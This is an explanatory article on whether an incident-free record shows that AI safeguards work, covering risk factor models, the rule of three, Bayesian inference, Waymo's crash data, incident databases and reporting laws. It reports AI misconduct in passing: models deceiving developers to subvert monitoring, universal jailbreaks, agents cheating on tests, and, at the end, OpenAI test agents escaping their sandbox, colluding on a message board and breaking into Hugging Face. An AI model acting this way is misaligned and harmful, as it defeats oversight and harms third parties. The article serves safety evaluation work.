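# Telling whether AI safeguards worked or the threat never came

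## Why an empty incident record has several explanations

AI developers, regulators and researchers keep records of the harm that AI systems cause, and use them to judge whether safeguards are working. For the gravest kinds of harm, the record for a particular model and year may well be empty. A developer that has gone a year without a serious incident cannot tell from the record alone whether its safeguards stopped the harm or there was little harm to stop. Perhaps nobody tried to do anything terrible with the model, or people tried and found it no use. Harm may also have happened without anyone connecting it to the model, and a year is short enough for luck to matter. The explanation affects what the developer should do next, since a year in which the model was too weak to hurt anyone is poor evidence about a stronger successor.

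### Incidents, near misses and severity

A serious incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to grave harm, though definitions of "grave" vary. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), counts a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of human rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. It uses "AI disaster" for a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society, possibly beyond its capacity to cope. It adds that seriousness depends heavily on context, and that smaller incidents can add up to a serious one.

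A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. In November 2026 an autonomous bus with six passengers in Toyooka, Japan, swerved away from a large oncoming vehicle and struck a stone wall. Nobody was hurt. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms, lists the crash as Incident 1825, in the same series as events that injured people. Perset and Aranda instead classify near misses as "hazards", separate from incidents.

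*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares existing definitions of an incident and shows that the choice between them has legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has already happened. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Such an event could therefore end an incident-free period under California's law but not under the EU's.

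Whether a record is quiet therefore depends on the severity of the incidents being counted. Many incidents below the gravest levels were recorded in 2026. The AI Incident Database rose from Incident 1361 at the end of January, according to Atherton (2026) in *AI Incident Roundup*, to at least 1828 by mid-November. These numbers do not measure how often harm occurs, because many entries concern older events and a cluster from Kosovo came from a deliberate search through local reporting, as Atherton (2026) explains in the roundup for May to July. A separate OECD monitor listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards by early October, and a British observatory had logged more than 1,600 cases in 2026 of AI systems slipping out of their users' control, as Eastern Eye (2026) reported.

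Even if an incident had to cause at least one death to count, few people would call the industry's record empty. The May-to-July entries include allegations that ChatGPT helped plan a mass shooting at Florida State University and that its maker, OpenAI, failed to intervene in conversations that preceded a suicide. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set its threshold at death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or a billion dollars in damage. A developer that adopts a threshold like that will report more years without incidents than one that counts single deaths, without being any safer. Developers can make their threshold explicit by using an existing scale, such as the one in MIT's incident tracker, which rates every entry in the AI Incident Database for severity across 13 categories of harm.

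### Threat, safeguard, exposure and detection

A threat is a person trying to cause harm with a model, or a model disposed to cause harm itself. Many incidents involve neither. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) identifies six routes to harm in the AI Incident Database, and half are unintentional, such as a system's errors or lapses by the people supervising it.

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harm from a model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set for a hypothetical developer. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and runs classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that block harmful inputs and outputs. It also checks users' identities, bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and pays people who report ways around these defenses.

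Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, counted in exchanges, users, runs or hours. With enough exposure, even a low incident rate produces many incidents. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, this is how AI companies came to be investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behavior, most of them without known real-world harm. Conversely, a model that hardly anyone uses can have an empty incident record for a year even if each use is quite dangerous.

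The detection rate is the share of incidents that somebody notices and records. An incident is recorded only if someone sees the harm, recognizes that an AI system contributed to it, and reports it to whoever keeps the record. If any of these steps fails, the record looks the same as if the incident had never happened.

### Splitting the record into factors

Risk analysts already break expected harm into parts. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) model AI-assisted cyberattacks with four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They object to developers' usual practice of adding safeguards once a model's test scores cross a capability threshold, because it doesn't measure the risk itself and so can't show how much the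 safeguards reduce it.

For an incident record, a similar product will do. It counts serious incidents instead of adding up damage, and it includes the detection rate:

R = A × c × (1 − s) × d

R is the expected number of serious incidents recorded over the period. A is the number of attempts to cause harm, and c is the chance that an attempt would cause serious harm without a safeguard. The safeguard stops a share s of those harms, so 1 − s is the share that gets through. The last factor, d, is the detection rate.

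For harm by the model itself, A is the number of times the model acts harmfully. Such actions can be frequent even when little harm results. In one set of tests in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1, an older model from Meta, attempted a violation in 82% of cases and carried one out in 41%. Restrictions in the test environment stopped the rest. A reviewer who looked only at outcomes would have missed half of the attempted violations.

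The values of A and c depend on what counts as an attempt. Clymer and colleagues count only cases in which a novice, someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Suppose there are 100 such attempts in a year, each with a one-in-ten chance of success without safeguards. An analyst who counted every alarming conversation might find 10,000 attempts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance. Either definition gives ten expected serious incidents a year without safeguards, but combining A from one with c from the other gives a wrong estimate.

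The value of s needs similar care, because many safeguards work by wasting an attacker's time. In Clymer and colleagues' model, expected damage is a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt, where a is the number of attempts, D is the damage from a success, f(t) is the distribution of time that people are willing to put in, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards lower p(t). Someone who works for 30 days but loses 20 of them to getting past the safeguards is only as likely to succeed as someone who works for 10 days with an unprotected model. Therefore, s is one minus the ratio of the integral with safeguards to the integral without them. It depends partly on the attackers, because the same classifier may stop nearly all the impatient ones and far fewer of those prepared to spend a year.

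Some people who cause harm with a model would have managed it with a search engine and a textbook, and their cases still enter the record. To isolate the model's uplift, i.e. how much it improves on the tools people already have, Clymer and colleagues subtract the risk that would exist if nobody had deployed the model. Deterrence is harder to handle. If identity checks and bans put people off before they begin, the number of attempts (A) falls, and the safeguard's success looks like an absence of threat. Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a fixed number of attempts per year, which simplifies the calculation but will not always hold.

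### Four explanations for the same record

The table gives four imaginary developers, each with a different reason for a quiet year.

| Explanation | A | c | s | d | Serious incidents expected | R (expected in the record) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards work | 100 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Almost nobody tries | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| The model is too weak | 100 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
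| Harm goes unseen | 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.005 | 10 | 0.05 |

In the row where safeguards work, 100 attempts would have led to 10 serious incidents without the safeguard. The safeguard stops 99% of these, leaving an expected 0.1 incidents. Half of incidents are recorded, so the expected number of recorded incidents, R, is 0.05. R is also 0.05 in the other rows, where no safeguard works. If incidents occur independently, the chance of an empty record is e^(−R), or about 0.95. Each of the four developers therefore has about a 95% chance of recording no incidents in a year.

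An empty record therefore doesn't help a reviewer choose among these explanations. A reviewer who thought beforehand that working safeguards were twice as likely as a weak model should still think so after seeing the record. But the developers are in very different positions, because where harm goes unseen, the expected number of serious incidents is 10, a hundred times the figure in the other rows.

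The differences also show up when conditions change. Suppose the developer of the weak model releases a more capable successor, which raises c from 0.001 to 0.1 and changes nothing else. R becomes 100 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 5, and the chance of another empty year drops below 1%. If that developer had credited its clean record to its safeguards and kept them for the new model, it would have been relying on safeguards that stopped nothing. The developer with working safeguards already faces c = 0.1, but its R is only 0.05.

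R also rises to 5 if 100 people try where one did before, or if the well-protected developer loses its safeguard. Where harm goes unseen, better detection alone could have the same effect. If d rose to 0.5, the expected number of recorded incidents would be five, although the world would be no more dangerous than before.

Clymer and colleagues distinguish the argument that a model is too weak to cause harm from the argument that its safeguards prevent harm. A developer can make an "inability" case only while its model, without safeguards, could not give meaningful help with the harm in question. Once tests show that it could, the developer has to base the case on the safeguards. Weakness is also specific to a kind of harm, so a low c for designing a pathogen is no reason to expect a low c for fraud. Hoffmann finds that harm has so far correlated only weakly with how capable a model is, and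 many of the recorded cases involve systems built for a single purpose.

A real year may not match any one row. Twenty attempts, a 5% chance of harm, a safeguard that stops 90% and a detection rate of 50% also give R = 0.05. Each factor contributes to that low figure, so a developer that credits the whole result to its safeguard overstates the safeguard's effect.

### Luck

In all four cases the empty record was the likely result, but a record can also be empty by luck. If the developer with working safeguards stopped 80% of harms instead of 99%, we would expect two serious incidents, one of them in the record, so R = 1. The chance of an empty record for the year would then be e^(−1), or 37%. Longer quiet periods make luck a less plausible explanation, by an amount that depends on the exposure.

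Luck plays a larger part when failures come in clusters. Clymer and colleagues assume that attempts are independent, but they also consider the sudden appearance of a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past the safeguards whatever the request. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that such a method circulates, and that the safeguard stops nothing for the whole of a year when one does and everything in other years. With 100 attempts, c = 0.1 and d = 0.5, a year with a universal jailbreak produces five recorded incidents on average, and other years produce none. R is then 0.25, five times the figure in the table, but the chance of an empty record is still 95%. If the same expected number of incidents arrived independently, that chance would be 78%.

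Telling the explanations apart takes evidence from outside the record. Checking how many known incidents the reporting channels caught gives an estimate of d, and traces of attempts in usage logs and investigations give an estimate of A. Tests of the model without its safeguards provide evidence about c. Evidence about s comes from comparing outcomes with and without the safeguard, and from red-teaming, in which people or machines try to defeat it.

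## How much a period without incidents can prove

A developer can use a year without incidents to estimate roughly how frequent incidents could have been, but not to determine why there were none. If one exchange in every hundred led to a serious incident, a developer would almost certainly have seen one after a thousand exchanges. Statisticians have a simple rule for calculating the highest incident rate consistent with seeing none.

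### The rule of three

Suppose that an incident has the same probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The highest plausible p is the value at which an empty record would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and the bound is

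p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without an incident, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is about one in 1,000 trials. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one incident would have been more than 95%. The actual rate may be far lower or even zero, so the bound is not an estimate of it.

The rule is popular in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read or write reports of operations without complications. A surgeon with 100 uneventful operations can't rule out a complication rate of 3%. The rule is an approximation, so Eypasch and colleagues apply it only to groups of more than 30 patients. With ten trials it gives a bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

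If the developer notices only a share d of incidents, the chance of a recorded incident in each trial is p × d, and the upper bound on p becomes 3/(n × d). After a million exchanges with no recorded incidents, the bound is 3 per million if the developer notices every incident, and 30 per million if it notices one in ten.

The rule sets np ≈ 3, so a period with no recorded incidents is compatible with an average of up to three over the same amount of use, however large n is. A developer with ten billion exchanges and no recorded incidents in a year can claim a tiny rate per exchange, but it can't rule out an average of three recorded incidents in years like that one. If use grows tenfold and the rate per exchange stays the same, the upper bound on the average for the next year is 30.

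Developers can also make the bound too pessimistic by adding up separate bounds. Suppose a developer tracks ten kinds of harm over a million exchanges and records none of them. Each kind has a bound of 3 per million, which add up to 30 per million for harm of any kind. But the developer recorded no harm of any kind in those million exchanges, so the bound on the total is still 3 per million. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule because the pessimism compounds beyond the 5% level analysts chose when they combine several such bounds.

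### How AI use breaks the assumptions

The rule assumes that the analyst knows the exposure, that trials are independent and that the rate is constant. AI use can break all of these assumptions.

Exposure is hard to measure because most exchanges could never become a serious incident. A request for help with a cover letter adds one to n but provides no evidence about bioterrorism. For misuse, a better unit is the attempt to cause harm. The developer in the previous section whose safeguards worked faced 100 attempts in a year. One in ten would have succeeded without a safeguard, and half of all incidents entered the record. Even if a reviewer knew all three numbers, a year with no recorded incidents would only put the chance of harm per attempt below 3/(100 × 0.5), or 6%. Without a safeguard it would be 10%, so the reviewer could conclude that the safeguard stops at least 40% of harms. Showing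 from the record alone that it stops 99%, as it does in the example, would take 6,000 attempts, or 60 years with no recorded incidents.

For harm by the model itself, the relevant trials are the occasions when it could have done something harmful and had some reason to. If a model would misbehave only with access to a particular kind of system, there are no relevant trials until somebody grants that access, no matter how many conversations the model has had.

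Attempts are not independent when one discovery affects many of them, as with the universal jailbreak in the previous section. If harm gets through only in years when such a jailbreak circulates, each year is a single trial, even if it contains thousands of attempts. The 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of harm in a given year is then 95% after one year without incidents, and still 45% after five.

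The rate is unlikely to stay constant either, because attackers learn and developers keep changing their safeguards. Even a fix can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. They see no way to gain confidence in the fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure. By that standard, a developer that updates its classifier every month never has more than a month of experience that fully applies to the current version.

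Replacing the model is a much bigger change. Strictly speaking, n goes back to zero, because nobody has used the new model yet. A developer might argue that the new model should be safe because it was built with the same methods as several safe ones. Littlewood and Strigini considered this argument for conventional software. If each product is an independent trial of the method, and the assessor starts out knowing nothing about how often the method succeeds, the probability that the next product succeeds after n successes in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five models without a serious incident, the chance that the sixth will fall short is one in seven. They thought even this was probably optimistic, since engineers had no way to measure how similar a new piece of software was to the old ones.

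Later statistical work allows some confidence to carry over from an old situation to a new one. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe methods for cases where there is evidence that a system is "no worse" in the new situation than in the old one. These methods could suit a developer that has retrained a classifier and changed nothing else. They are poorly suited to a more capable model, which may be less safe than the old one.

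### What an empty year shows about a safeguard

The rule of three puts an upper bound on the rate of incidents, but it doesn't show whether the safeguard or a lack of threats explains their absence. To compare these explanations, we can use Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a probability for each one and updates it based on how likely a period without incidents would be if that explanation were true.

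Suppose a safeguard stops either 99% of harms or none. Suppose also that, without a safeguard, the threat would produce either five recorded incidents a year (high) or 0.05 (low). If incidents are independent, the chance of a year without incidents is again e^(−R).

If we know that the threat is high, a year without incidents is strong evidence that the safeguard works. A working safeguard would bring R down to 0.05 and make such a year 95% likely, compared with 0.7% for a useless safeguard, a likelihood ratio of about 141 to 1. If we know that the threat is low, a year without incidents is nearly certain with a working safeguard and 95% likely with a useless one, so the ratio is only about 1.05 to 1.

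Usually we don't know the level of the threat. The table gives each combination the same starting probability.

| Threat | Safeguard | Expected recorded incidents (R) | Chance of an empty year | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Works | 0.05 | 95.1% | 25% | 32.7% |
| High | Stops nothing | 5 | 0.7% | 25% | 0.2% |
| Low | Works | 0.0005 | 99.95% | 25% | 34.4% |
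| Low | Stops nothing | 0.05 | 95.1% | 25% | 32.7% |

The year without incidents nearly rules out one combination, a high threat with a useless safeguard, and leaves the other three about equally likely. Such a year is about twice as likely if the safeguard works as if it doesn't, so the probability that it works rises from 50% to 67%. The probability that the threat was high falls from 50% to about 33%.

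These updates are modest, and acting on them as if they were strong would be risky. Suppose the threat is high the following year. There is still a one-in-three chance that the safeguard does nothing, so we should expect about 1.7 recorded incidents, whereas a developer that took the quiet year as proof that its safeguard works would expect 0.05.

A second year without incidents, at the same threat level, would raise the ratio in favor of the safeguard only from 2.04 to 2.10. The first year had already made a high threat with a useless safeguard very unlikely, and a low threat produces quiet years whether or not the safeguard works. Evidence about the threat would help far more than waiting longer. If we had concluded from usage logs beforehand that there was a 90% chance of a high threat, the same single quiet year would have favored the safeguard by more than 9 to 1.

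The two levels of threat and the all-or-nothing safeguard are simplifications. A real analysis would spread the probability over many values, but the same problem would remain, because an analyst who allows for a very low threat can always use that to explain the lack of incidents.

### Proving very low failure rates

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants faced a version of this problem decades ago. An often quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that this still leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They asked whether testing could show that software met requirements like this.

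They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no prior opinion about it. After a failure-free period of length t₀, the probability of going a further time t without failure is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for time t₀ without failing has a t₀/(t + t₀) chance of running for a further time t without failing. If t equals t₀, that chance is one half, so an observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first watch a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. A developer with one year without incidents has a one-in-eleven chance of ten more.

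Prior knowledge can shorten the wait only if it is already strong. In another of their examples, an observer who wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe that figure before testing begins. Some complex systems are extraordinarily reliable, but engineers learn this from long use of many copies. Telephone switches in the Bell system reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

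Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion by calculating how long it would take to see a single failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testing one copy until it fails would take an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Ten copies would need about 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies would need 114. Fixing faults as they appeared would also take too long. Extrapolating from the error rates of one experimental program, Butler and Finelli found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

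Driverless cars need a far less demanding standard, since human drivers are the comparison, but it is still hard to meet. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, used the exact form of the rule of three:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' fatality rate was no higher, a company would need them to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for the injury rate.

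These figures assume that the cars kill no one. Cars that sometimes kill people need many more miles, because the company then has to compare two fatality rates. Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars with a fatality rate 20% below the human one would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to give an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement at 95% confidence. Their hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would take about 500 years to drive that far.

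Larger fleets shorten all these times. Kalra's 2016 commentary, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, noted that 10,000 cars could cover the fatality-free distance in six weeks. AI developers have the same advantage on a larger scale. Ten million copies of a model, running continuously, would accumulate Butler and Finelli's ten billion hours in about six weeks. But the public would bear the risk during those weeks, and most of the hours would involve no threat.

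### Conservative Bayesian inference

Prior beliefs matter a great deal here, but few people could honestly assign a probability to every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only one or two beliefs that they can defend. The method then searches all the complete sets of prior beliefs that agree with them and reports the lowest confidence that any of those sets would justify after seeing the evidence.

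In the basic version, which Salako and Zhao review, the assessor has a confidence θ that the system's failure probability is no higher than a demanding target, ε. They want to know how confident they can be, after n trials without failure, that it is below a looser limit, b. The most pessimistic prior places all of θ exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the target. It places the remaining 1 − θ just above b, where the system breaches the limit but is as likely as possible to produce a clean record anyway. The assessor's confidence after the trials is then at least

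θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, the assessor starts out 75% confident that safety software fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. The formula gives 88% confidence after 10,000 failure-free tests and 98% after 30,000. An assessor who started at 10% would be only 62% confident after 30,000 tests. For an AI safeguard, the starting confidence would have to come from something other than the incident record, such as red-team results.

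An assessor can use the pessimistic prior without believing it. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the prior is a conservative reading of the evidence, consistent with the beliefs the assessor has stated. As the assessor specifies more of their beliefs, the result approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian analysis.

Salako and Zhao found that when an assessor using this method suspects that the trials are not independent, confidence rises with the first failure-free tests but eventually starts to fall. Software that fails once in 100,000 demands has almost no chance of getting through a million without a failure. If it does, the tests may be easier than real use, or the people checking the results may be missing failures. In some of their scenarios, an assessor should have more confidence in a system that has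 failed a few times than in one that never has.

A period without incidents may mean that nobody capable attacked the model, or that the AI developer's reporting channels don't work. A few near misses or minor incidents can make a record without serious incidents more convincing, because they show that threats existed and that somebody noticed them.

If the software might be completely free of faults, confidence levels off instead of collapsing. Suppose an assessor sees a 70% chance that the software is perfect and a 10% chance that successive test results are positively correlated. With the most pessimistic prior, their confidence never rises above about 87.5%, no matter how many tests the software passes. They need another kind of evidence to tell whether the software is perfect or the tests can't reveal its failures. Few AI developers could use even this limited reassurance, since it depends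 on a real chance that the safeguard never fails.

### Why Waymo's record is more informative

Some safety records support strong conclusions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 the company estimates for average human drivers in the same areas. In September 2026 Waymo put the difference over those miles at 841 injury crashes.

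Waymo knows its exposure because it knows how far its cars have driven. The hazard is also fairly steady. Pedestrians step into the road and other drivers run red lights, but they don't search for weaknesses in Waymo's software. Human drivers provide the comparison group. At their rate, the same mileage would have led to about 1,020 injury crashes, so a lack of danger can't explain Waymo's low number. Detection is also good, because federal rules require Waymo to report every crash in which someone alleges an injury.

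With this information, even a record with no incidents can be useful. Waymo recorded no crashes involving serious injury or death in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta. The table applies the rule of three to each city, using Waymo's mileage and human benchmarks.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Human rate per million miles | Crashes expected at the human rate | Upper bound on Waymo's rate per million miles |
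|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 10.1 | 0.045 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 3.6 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 1.9 | 0.35 |

Waymo's cars have had no crashes of this severity in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, but the number expected at the human crash rate differs between the cities. In Los Angeles, the upper bound on Waymo's rate is less than a third of the human rate, which is strong evidence that its cars are safer there. In Austin, the bound is only slightly below the human rate. In Atlanta, it is above the human rate, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having no such crashes.

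The comparison has weaknesses. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate for crashes that people don't report to the police and for the parts of each city where its taxis drive, but not for the time of day. Its figures leave out freeways. It also counts a crash as serious only once there is a police report, so a few recent cases may be missing. However, an outside analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, reached a similar conclusion. The institute's researchers classified the company's crashes themselves and found 64 that were serious enough for a police report over about 50 million driverless miles.

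Waymo's total mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for fatalities. But that target applied only to a fleet with no deaths, and the company says it still hasn't driven enough to compare fatal crashes statistically. Its analysis also pools many software releases, because splitting the miles between them would leave too few for each. Waymo therefore doesn't use the crash record to approve new software, and instead evaluates each release separately before deployment. An AI developer has even more reason to evaluate each release before deployment, since it usually has no count of real attempts to misuse its model and no comparison group.

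### Catastrophes that nobody survives to record

A different objection concerns the very worst events. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people will underestimate the risk of catastrophes that could have wiped them out, because only survivors can look back at the record. Suppose that a catastrophe had probability P of happening in the past and would have killed everyone with probability Q. Among histories that contain survivors, the share with a catastrophe in them is

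P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ)

Suppose a catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening and a 90% chance of killing everyone if it did. Survivors would then have only a 9% chance of finding it in their past. If it were certain to kill everyone, survivors would never find it in their past, however likely it was. On this view, a past without extinctions is no evidence that extinction is unlikely.

Critics reply that survival is itself evidence. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that the historical record is biased in the way the argument requires. If a catastrophe certain to kill everyone had a 50% chance of happening, humanity had a 50% chance of still being here, and if it had a 1% chance, humanity had a 99% chance. By ordinary inference, our existence therefore favors the lower risk by about 2 to 1. The original argument takes survival for granted, which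 leaves this evidence out. Whether that is legitimate depends on how people should reason about their own existence, which philosophers still dispute. For natural risks, researchers can also use evidence that would exist whether or not humans had survived. Astronomers, for example, can estimate how often large asteroids strike from craters on the Moon.

The argument makes little difference to most AI incident records, since even an incident that killed a million people would leave plenty of others to record it. It matters only when someone cites humanity's survival so far as evidence that AI will not cause extinction. A more ordinary selection effect is likely to matter more often. If developers withdraw models after bad incidents, the models still in use will have cleaner records than all models ever released. A reviewer estimating how often models cause serious harm therefore needs to include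 the withdrawn ones.

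## Checking whether a serious incident would have been noticed and recorded

A reviewer who knows nothing about the detection rate, d, can't say much about how many serious incidents occurred, even after a year with none recorded. Reviewers can look for missed incidents in public databases, legally required reports, and developers' own logs. They can also estimate how many incidents none of these searches found.

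### How public databases collect cases

Most public databases of AI incidents start from news reports. The OECD's monitor scans reputable media for reports of harm. At AIAAIC, a repository of AI "incidents and controversies", editors select cases by hand from public sources and also accept submissions. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions too, and publishes a leaderboard of submitters to encourage more reports, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

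These databases can differ widely in which incidents they record. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,331 incidents involving children. They took 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. They removed duplicates, so a case that appeared in several databases may count toward only one. Even so, a researcher who searched only the AI Incident Database would probably have missed most of these cases.

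News-based databases also depend on someone mentioning the AI system. In October 2024, a student in Zurich stabbed three five-year-old boys, seriously injuring them. Nearly two years later, press reports on the indictment revealed that he had allegedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack, and the AI Incident Database added it as Incident 1691 in September 2026. A count of serious AI incidents made at the end of 2024 would have left it out, even though the attack itself was publicly known.

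Two newer collections focus on AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves using software tools. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR took 18 from its own tests and 24 from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from reports that Anthropic published alongside new models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have more cases only because it published more, so these counts don't show that its models misbehave more often.

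METR also listed only some of its own cases. Its evaluators had judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating, and it chose the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review. It warns that companies could have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

The second collection, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), is larger, with 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates removed 115. They set aside another 52 leads because they couldn't retrieve a supporting source.

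### Why the counts are not rates

The registry's main analysis covers 336 records in which an agent built on generative AI took the action itself. Somebody suffered real harm in 81 of them, or 24%. Kumar and colleagues explain that this percentage mostly reflects how the cases reached them, so it should not be read as the chance that an agent failure causes harm.

Their full catalog of 487 records shows why. Of these, 202 describe attacks in the wild or agents failing without any attacker, and 179 of those involved real harm. The other 285 come from researchers who demonstrated a weakness or reported it to the company responsible, and only five of those involved real harm. If security researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the share of records with real harm would fall, even if agents harmed as many people as before.

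One security blog accounts for 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Excluding them raises the share of records that involved real harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

The registry doesn't establish whether autonomy raises the risk of harm, although the share of records with real harm is 8% for agents that need a person's approval and 54% for fully autonomous ones. The first group contains only two records of attacks in the wild or unprovoked failures, while the second contains 33, so the difference could come from the kinds of cases that people disclose about each type of agent. To learn whether autonomy raises the risk, researchers would need to know how much people use each type and compare otherwise similar systems.

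None of these collections can show how often incidents happen, because they lack a denominator, such as the number of tasks that agents performed, and nobody knows how many incidents went unreported. NASA likewise warns that its voluntary aviation reports can't show how often problems occur or whether they are becoming more common. The collections can still show what can go wrong. For example, the Agent Incident Registry contains 92 failures that needed no attacker, while all 1,054 cases in one well-known security test for agents require one.

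A reviewer who finds no recorded incidents can best use a public database as a list of known events. The reviewer can take incidents that came to light independently, such as through court cases, and check how many the developer's own reporting channels had already caught.

### What the law requires developers to report

Mandatory reporting is new, but it could fill some of the gaps that journalists leave. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

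In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, "without undue delay", a phrase the Act does not define. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

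California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law has four categories of such incidents:

- Somebody gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. California Assembly staff summarized catastrophic risks as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage.
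- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, under the conditions that the first section described.

New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Three of the four categories require actual harm. If a model broke into several companies but injured nobody and caused well under a billion dollars in damage, the incident would therefore not have to be reported unless the deception category applied.

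The public may not learn about reportable incidents either. The California law, as published by Counsel Stack, exempts these reports from the state's public records act. An outsider who finds no reports can't tell whether developers filed none or the state kept them confidential.

### How the Hugging Face breach became known

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents were supposed to stay inside isolated test environments, but some of them reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, about 1,200 agents had been using an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack.

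OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to July 11–13. KQED reported that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut it down by itself. Hugging Face also disclosed the break-in publicly before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on July 19, six days after the compromise had ended. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials its investigation had found. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already revoked them, which is how OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

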